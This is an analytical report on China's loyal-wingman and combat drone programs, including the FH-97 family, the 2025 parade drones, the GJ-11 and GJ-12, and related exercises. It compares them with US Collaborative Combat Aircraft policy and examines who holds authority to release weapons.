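The state rocket builder China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) showed a mock-up of the FH-97 drone at the Zhuhai airshow in 2021. The Drive's *China Is Cloning Kratos' XQ-58A Valkyrie Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle Concept* lists its similarities to the Valkyrie. Both aircraft have a body with sloping sides, sharply swept wings, a V-shaped tail and an air intake on top. Their weapons bay doors also have similar saw-tooth edges, which reduce radar reflections.

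CASC added an optical sensor under the nose and used two small engines where the Valkyrie has one, which The Drive attributes to the limits of China's engine industry. India and Russia had also chosen similar shapes for their own wingmen, but the FH-97 matches the Valkyrie even in small details, and the Valkyrie had been flying in public for more than two years. This makes the FH-97 the clearest case of copying among these aircraft, at least on the outside. A mock-up doesn't show the software or how well the drone would fly.

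A year later CASC presented a model of the FH-97A with intakes on the sides of its body and the sensor above its nose. The War Zone's *All The Air Combat Developments Out Of China's Massive Air Show* described a new CASC drone at that show as drawing heavily on the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed in Australia.

Deng Shuai, chief engineer for uncrewed systems at CASC's Feihong company, described the FH-97A to the *Global Times*, and the Taiwanese newspaper *China Times* relayed his account. He called the drone a sensor, an ammunition store and an intelligent assistant for the pilot. Its internal bay would hold eight small air-to-air missiles. It could scout ahead of a fighter, jam or attack air defenses, or fly toward the enemy first and send back target data precise enough for the fighter to shoot. This last role is close to the American idea of a wingman that uses its radar while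 the fighter stays silent.

Deng also said that such drones would help make up for limited numbers of crewed aircraft and for aging ones. American officials make the same argument about their own fleet. It fits China less well because China was adding crewed stealth fighters quickly. Deng may have borrowed the argument from American sources or had foreign customers in mind. *FH-97A真機珠海航展首度曝光！* (2026), from the Hong Kong news site HK01, suggests that a drone for both air combat and ground attack would appeal to medium-sized countries that cannot afford a separate type for each.

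CASC brought a full-size FH-97A to the December 2026 Zhuhai show, with the intake on top again. HK01 reports that analysts attribute the change to wind tunnel and flight test results, while *中国无人战机飞鸿-97A迎真机首秀*, in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao, calls the reason unclear. A company simply copying a foreign aircraft would have little reason to move the intake twice in five years. The 2021 and 2022 models probably began as imitations, but CASC's own engineering seems to have shaped the aircraft that followed.

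CASC's FH-97A has very probably flown. UA.News' *China shows apparently full-sized FH-97A drone in Zhuhai* (2026), which relays a report by The War Zone, describes images of flight tests and a takeoff from an ordinary runway. In using a runway, the aircraft is closer to the CCA than to the original Valkyrie. State television also claims many test flights and drills against opponents, but the accounts give no dates, opponents or results. The public evidence for the original FH-97 is a mock-up.

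The full-size FH-97A carries PLA Air Force markings, which do not prove that the air force has bought it.

### The parade drones close to CCA in size

Trucks carried four new types of jet combat drone through Beijing in the parade of September 3, 2025. China gave no names for them at the time, so Kadidal (2025), in *China accelerates air combat modernisation*, an analysis for the defense publisher Janes, used the working labels CCA 1 to CCA 4:

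| Label | Shape | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| CCA 1 | Swept wings, slanted tail fins, intake on top | Resembles the Valkyrie, with the intake farther forward |
| CCA 2 | Diamond-shaped wings, slanted tail fins, intake on top | Serial number 53431 |
| CCA 3 | Tailless, with a cranked rear edge to the wing | Wingspan of almost 13 meters; wings appear to fold |
| CCA 4 | Tailless, with diamond-shaped wings | About 18 meters long, wingspan of 11.7 meters; optical targeting system under the nose |

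Janes links the serial numbers to a drone unit at Hotan in Xinjiang, a test site for new aircraft.

CCA 1 and CCA 2 are the smaller pair and come closest to the American program. Aita Moriki, an analyst at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, compared one of the parade drones, probably CCA 1, with General Atomics' YFQ-42A. He described the Chinese drone as a redesigned FH-97 with a single intake on top. The YFQ-42A had first flown seven days before the parade, so Chinese designers could not have used its flight results. General Atomics had shown a model of its design in September 2024, but a year is a short time to copy a jet and build one. If CCA 1 is based on a foreign design, the Valkyrie is a more likely source.

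CCA 2 is harder to match with any American aircraft. Before the 2026 Zhuhai show, its maker displayed it under a military designation, GJ-12 (攻击-12). 许's *有片｜九三閱兵｢53431｣正名｢攻擊-12｣*, another HK01 report, says a display board listed its missions as suppressing air defenses, helping to win control of the air, and supporting ground troops at close range. Its tail fins make it easier to control but also easier to detect from some directions. The report says the designers gained speed and agility in return.

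The GJ-12 looks like a separate Chinese design for much the same need as the CCA. Kendall said in 2024 that the Air Force would start with air superiority and expected strike missions to come later, but the GJ-12's makers list attacks on air defenses and support for ground troops from the start.

It is unclear how close these drones are to service. Before the parade, Chinese officials said that all the equipment on display was domestically made and in active use. Aita inferred from this that the new drone had probably entered mass production, and that China was choosing to expand quickly while the Americans concentrated on quality. His conclusion depends on the officials' claim being true. Inside Unmanned Systems' *China Reveals Large New Stealth Fighter Drones, Collaborative Combat Aircraft* noted that the smaller drones seemed less detailed than the larger ones and said that some of the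 aircraft might be mock-ups.

The GJ-12's designation is better evidence than the parade, since the PLA usually announces such names late in a program, but it does not show how many exist. The aircraft the public has seen may also be a poor sample. J. Michael Dahm told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Chinese Parade Emphasizes Operational Fifth-Gen Fighters, Unmanned Aircraft*, that the PLA was showing "exactly what they want us to see." In August 2025, The Aviationist quoted another analyst, Rick Joe, who called the FH-97 family "just a tiny sliver of industry effort".

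### The larger tailless drones

Parade announcers called CCA 3 and CCA 4 "unmanned air dominance planes". CCA 4 is about 18 meters long, roughly three times the length Huanqiu gives for the YFQ-44A. Inside Unmanned Systems compares it in size to the J-10, a crewed Chinese fighter, and describes it as apparently designed to fly faster than sound. The engine nozzles, access panels and landing gear looked real, which suggests a prototype or a very elaborate mock-up. Janes judges that both aircraft are probably prototypes for operational testing, which contradicts the official claim that everything in the parade was already in service.

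The US Air Force has no public program for an uncrewed jet of this kind, so Chinese designers had no American aircraft to copy. They did use some familiar features, such as CCA 4's air intakes, which are like those of the F-35. But a drone the size of a fighter departs from the American approach, and it fits Wang's emphasis on high performance better than the FH-97A does.

Size also affects the balance between distribution and concentration that Wang discussed. A larger aircraft can carry a bigger radar, more missiles and more fuel on one airframe, so it could accompany a J-20 over long distances, but each loss would cost more. China is also building small drones and, at least in public, has not had to choose between large and small.

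It is unclear whether the big drones would fly with crewed fighters or alone. CCA 3's folding wings suggest use at sea, but Kadidal saw no tail hook and no sign of the strengthened landing gear that a carrier aircraft normally needs.

AVIC presented another unusual idea at Zhuhai in 2026, a light stealth fighter with crewed and uncrewed versions. Global Times' *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept designed for both manned, unmanned operations* gives a top speed of Mach 1.5 and an internal payload of about 600 kilograms. The commentator Fu Qianshao said the uncrewed version could carry extra fuel in place of the cockpit. A pilot would also understand the limits of a wingman that flies much like the pilot's own aircraft. Fu said the Americans had considered something similar for the F-35 but never built it. AVIC displayed only models, so this is evidence of what its designers want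 to sell.

None of the four parade jets resembles the cheap, box-launched propeller drones that Zhang and Dong recommended in 2025.

### American reluctance to buy independent combat drones

The US Air Force once worked on stealthy drones that would fight without a crewed aircraft nearby, including Boeing's X-45A, which flew in the early 2000s. The service had lost interest, at least publicly, by the early 2010s. When reporters asked in September 2024 whether it would return to the idea, General David Allvin, then chief of staff, said the Air Force was concentrating on CCA and teams of people and machines, according to The War Zone's *No Flying Wing UCAVs Being Developed By U.S. Air Force*. He said he would consider a flying-wing combat drone if a mission required one, and added that "we have some capabilities" for independent operations, which may refer to secret work.

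Kendall's reason was that armed CCA had to be "under tight control", which for him included secure line-of-sight radio links between aircraft. A CCA that lost communications would return to base by default, and Kendall accepted that this would take it out of the fight.

Andrew Hunter, then the Air Force's acquisition chief, gave two more reasons: the laws of war require people to take part in key decisions about weapons, and autonomous systems are still maturing. If the software improves, only his legal reason will remain. The Air Force already expected each crewed aircraft to control more drones than Kendall's first estimate of three to five.

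China continued with the kind of aircraft that the Americans had dropped. The GJ-11, which the PLA first showed in 2019, is a tailless flying-wing drone with two internal weapons bays. Satellite images from July 2024 show two of them at Malan, a drone test base in Xinjiang. Earlier American aircraft had a similar shape, but the United States never decided to bring such a drone into service. The War Zone describes the GJ-11 as highly autonomous, in contrast with CCA that stay close to a pilot.

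Chinese state television has since shown people controlling the GJ-11 closely. According to Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone*, operators work in a mobile ground cabin throughout the flight and send the aircraft instructions about its attitude. A transport aircraft can carry the cabin to the front. Two of the operators, Shi Xiaoran and Fu Ting, took part in the drone's first live-fire strike. Știrile ProTV's *Noi imagini cu drona „invizibilă” a Chinei*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports Shi as saying that thick cloud nearly kept the drone from finding its target. The drone found and hit the target on a second pass.

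On this evidence, the GJ-11 can operate without a fighter but still relies on human controllers. The American and Chinese arrangements differ mainly in where the controller sits. A ground cabin far behind the front protects the operators but depends on a long radio link, which Chinese authors have described as a weakness. It also does not fit the recommendation of Lü Jinhu and colleagues, who considered it inevitable that control would move from the ground into a crewed aircraft.

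A 2026 opinion column in HK01 suggests that the PLA could use both methods. Ground operators would be enough for a planned attack on a fixed target. But software may misidentify a mobile missile launcher that appears only briefly, or follow a decoy, so the columnist would have a fighter pilot identify the target and direct the attack. The columnist is very favorable to the GJ-11 and cites no PLA document, but the reasoning matches the doubts that Chinese technical papers express about autonomous drones.

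### What the exercises show

In August 2023, Chinese state media reported joint training between a GJ-2 armed drone and two J-16 fighters. The GJ-2 is propeller-driven and cannot keep pace with a J-16. A Chinese expert quoted in DefenseMirror's *Chinese Air Force Demos Fighter Jet- Attack Drone Teaming* proposed that the fighters could attack first and leave the drone to watch the area, or the drone could scout first and call in the fighters.

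The expert also said that data links would connect the drone and the fighters. CASI was more doubtful, because target data in the drill went through a ground station. This arrangement is only level 1 on the NATO scale for helicopter crews, and if the station fails, the pilot receives no target data. Other reports from that month show that ground stations were central to how the PLA used the drone. A GJ-2 regiment in the Western Theater Command was practising long-distance remote control, and Janes noted a satellite antenna on its mobile ground station.

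The drill was therefore useful cooperation between a drone and fighters that the PLA already owned, but it did not involve a copy of the loyal wingman or a rival design.

In June 2026, CASI examined a case involving better aircraft. It concluded that the 9th Aviation Brigade, at Wuhu in eastern China, had helped validate tactics for teaming the J-20 with drones. The brigade was among the first to fly the J-20, so it would be a natural choice for such work. Indian Defense News' *AI-Powered Loyal Wingmen Join Chinese Fighter Pilot Training* (2026) says these trials began in 2024 and included missions in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft penetrated enemy defenses together.

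CASI inferred the brigade's role from a maintainer's claim. A maintainer may know which aircraft flew and what preparation they needed, but is less likely to know how the pilots divided the work. The word "validate" could also cover anything from simulator sessions to flights with real drones. The claim makes it plausible that a front-line J-20 unit was testing such tactics while Wang and other designers were publishing their proposals, but it does not show whether the unit used American methods.

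In November 2025, the PLA Air Force released footage of a GJ-11 drone flying with a J-20 and a J-16D, which jams radars. Wei's *PLA shows first footage of Chinese GJ-11 drone* describes it as the first public footage of Chinese crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together. Wang Ya'nan, who edits a popular Chinese aviation magazine, thought it probably came from a drill and showed some maturity, according to EurAsian Times. But The Aviationist's *China Shows GJ-11 UCAV Flying with J-20 in First Public Clip* (2025) points out that the aircraft only fly in formation, and that the drone may have been controlled from the ground.

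An American CCA publicly reached about the same stage by September 2026, most of a year after China. The Americans had shown more in the Eglin exercise, where fighter crews gave orders to Valkyries, though those were simpler drones.

The J-20 in the video has one seat. In statements by Chinese officials and in concept pictures, the two-seat J-20S more often controls the drones. Aita describes a plan in which the person in the back seat manages several drones with help from AI while the pilot flies. A second seat, which the American F-22 and F-35 lack, is a practical response to Chinese authors' worry about overloading the commander in the crewed aircraft.

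By November 2026, a brigade in the Southern Theater Command had added loyal wingmen to the ground simulators that its younger pilots use. The exercises include waves of enemy aircraft and electronic interference. A unit can prepare in simulators for aircraft it has not received, so the training does not show that the brigade has any wingmen.

### Who may order these aircraft to fire

Airframes and parades do not show who has the authority to release weapons. A weapons bay shows only that a drone can carry missiles. The GJ-11's operators sit in a ground cabin, but they might need a commander's clearance for every strike, or they might be free to attack anything in an assigned area.

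The War Zone asks whether China will share American concerns about autonomous attacks, and Inside Unmanned Systems suggests that China may be less restrictive. Neither article cites a Chinese rule or exercise as evidence. If anything, the footage of operators in a cabin suggests close human control of the GJ-11, although state television chose what to film.

Chinese statements about the aircraft are more informative than the aircraft's shapes, but still incomplete. State television has said that drones can release guided weapons under the coordination of crewed aircraft, which could mean that the pilot orders each shot or only assigns the task. According to HK01, the FH-97A's developer says the aircraft completes the whole cycle of detection, control, attack and damage assessment (偵、控、打、評) by itself after "human authorization" (人工授權).

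The developer's phrase does not specify when the person gives authorization, or whether that person is a pilot, a ground operator or a commander. HK01 assumes that the drone first finds a target and sends the picture back, and that the fighter's pilot then gives permission to fire, which would keep a human in the loop for firing. But the developer's cycle begins with detection. If the person gives authorization before the cycle starts, the drone could find and attack a target that nobody has seen, which would make it an autonomous weapon under the American directive.
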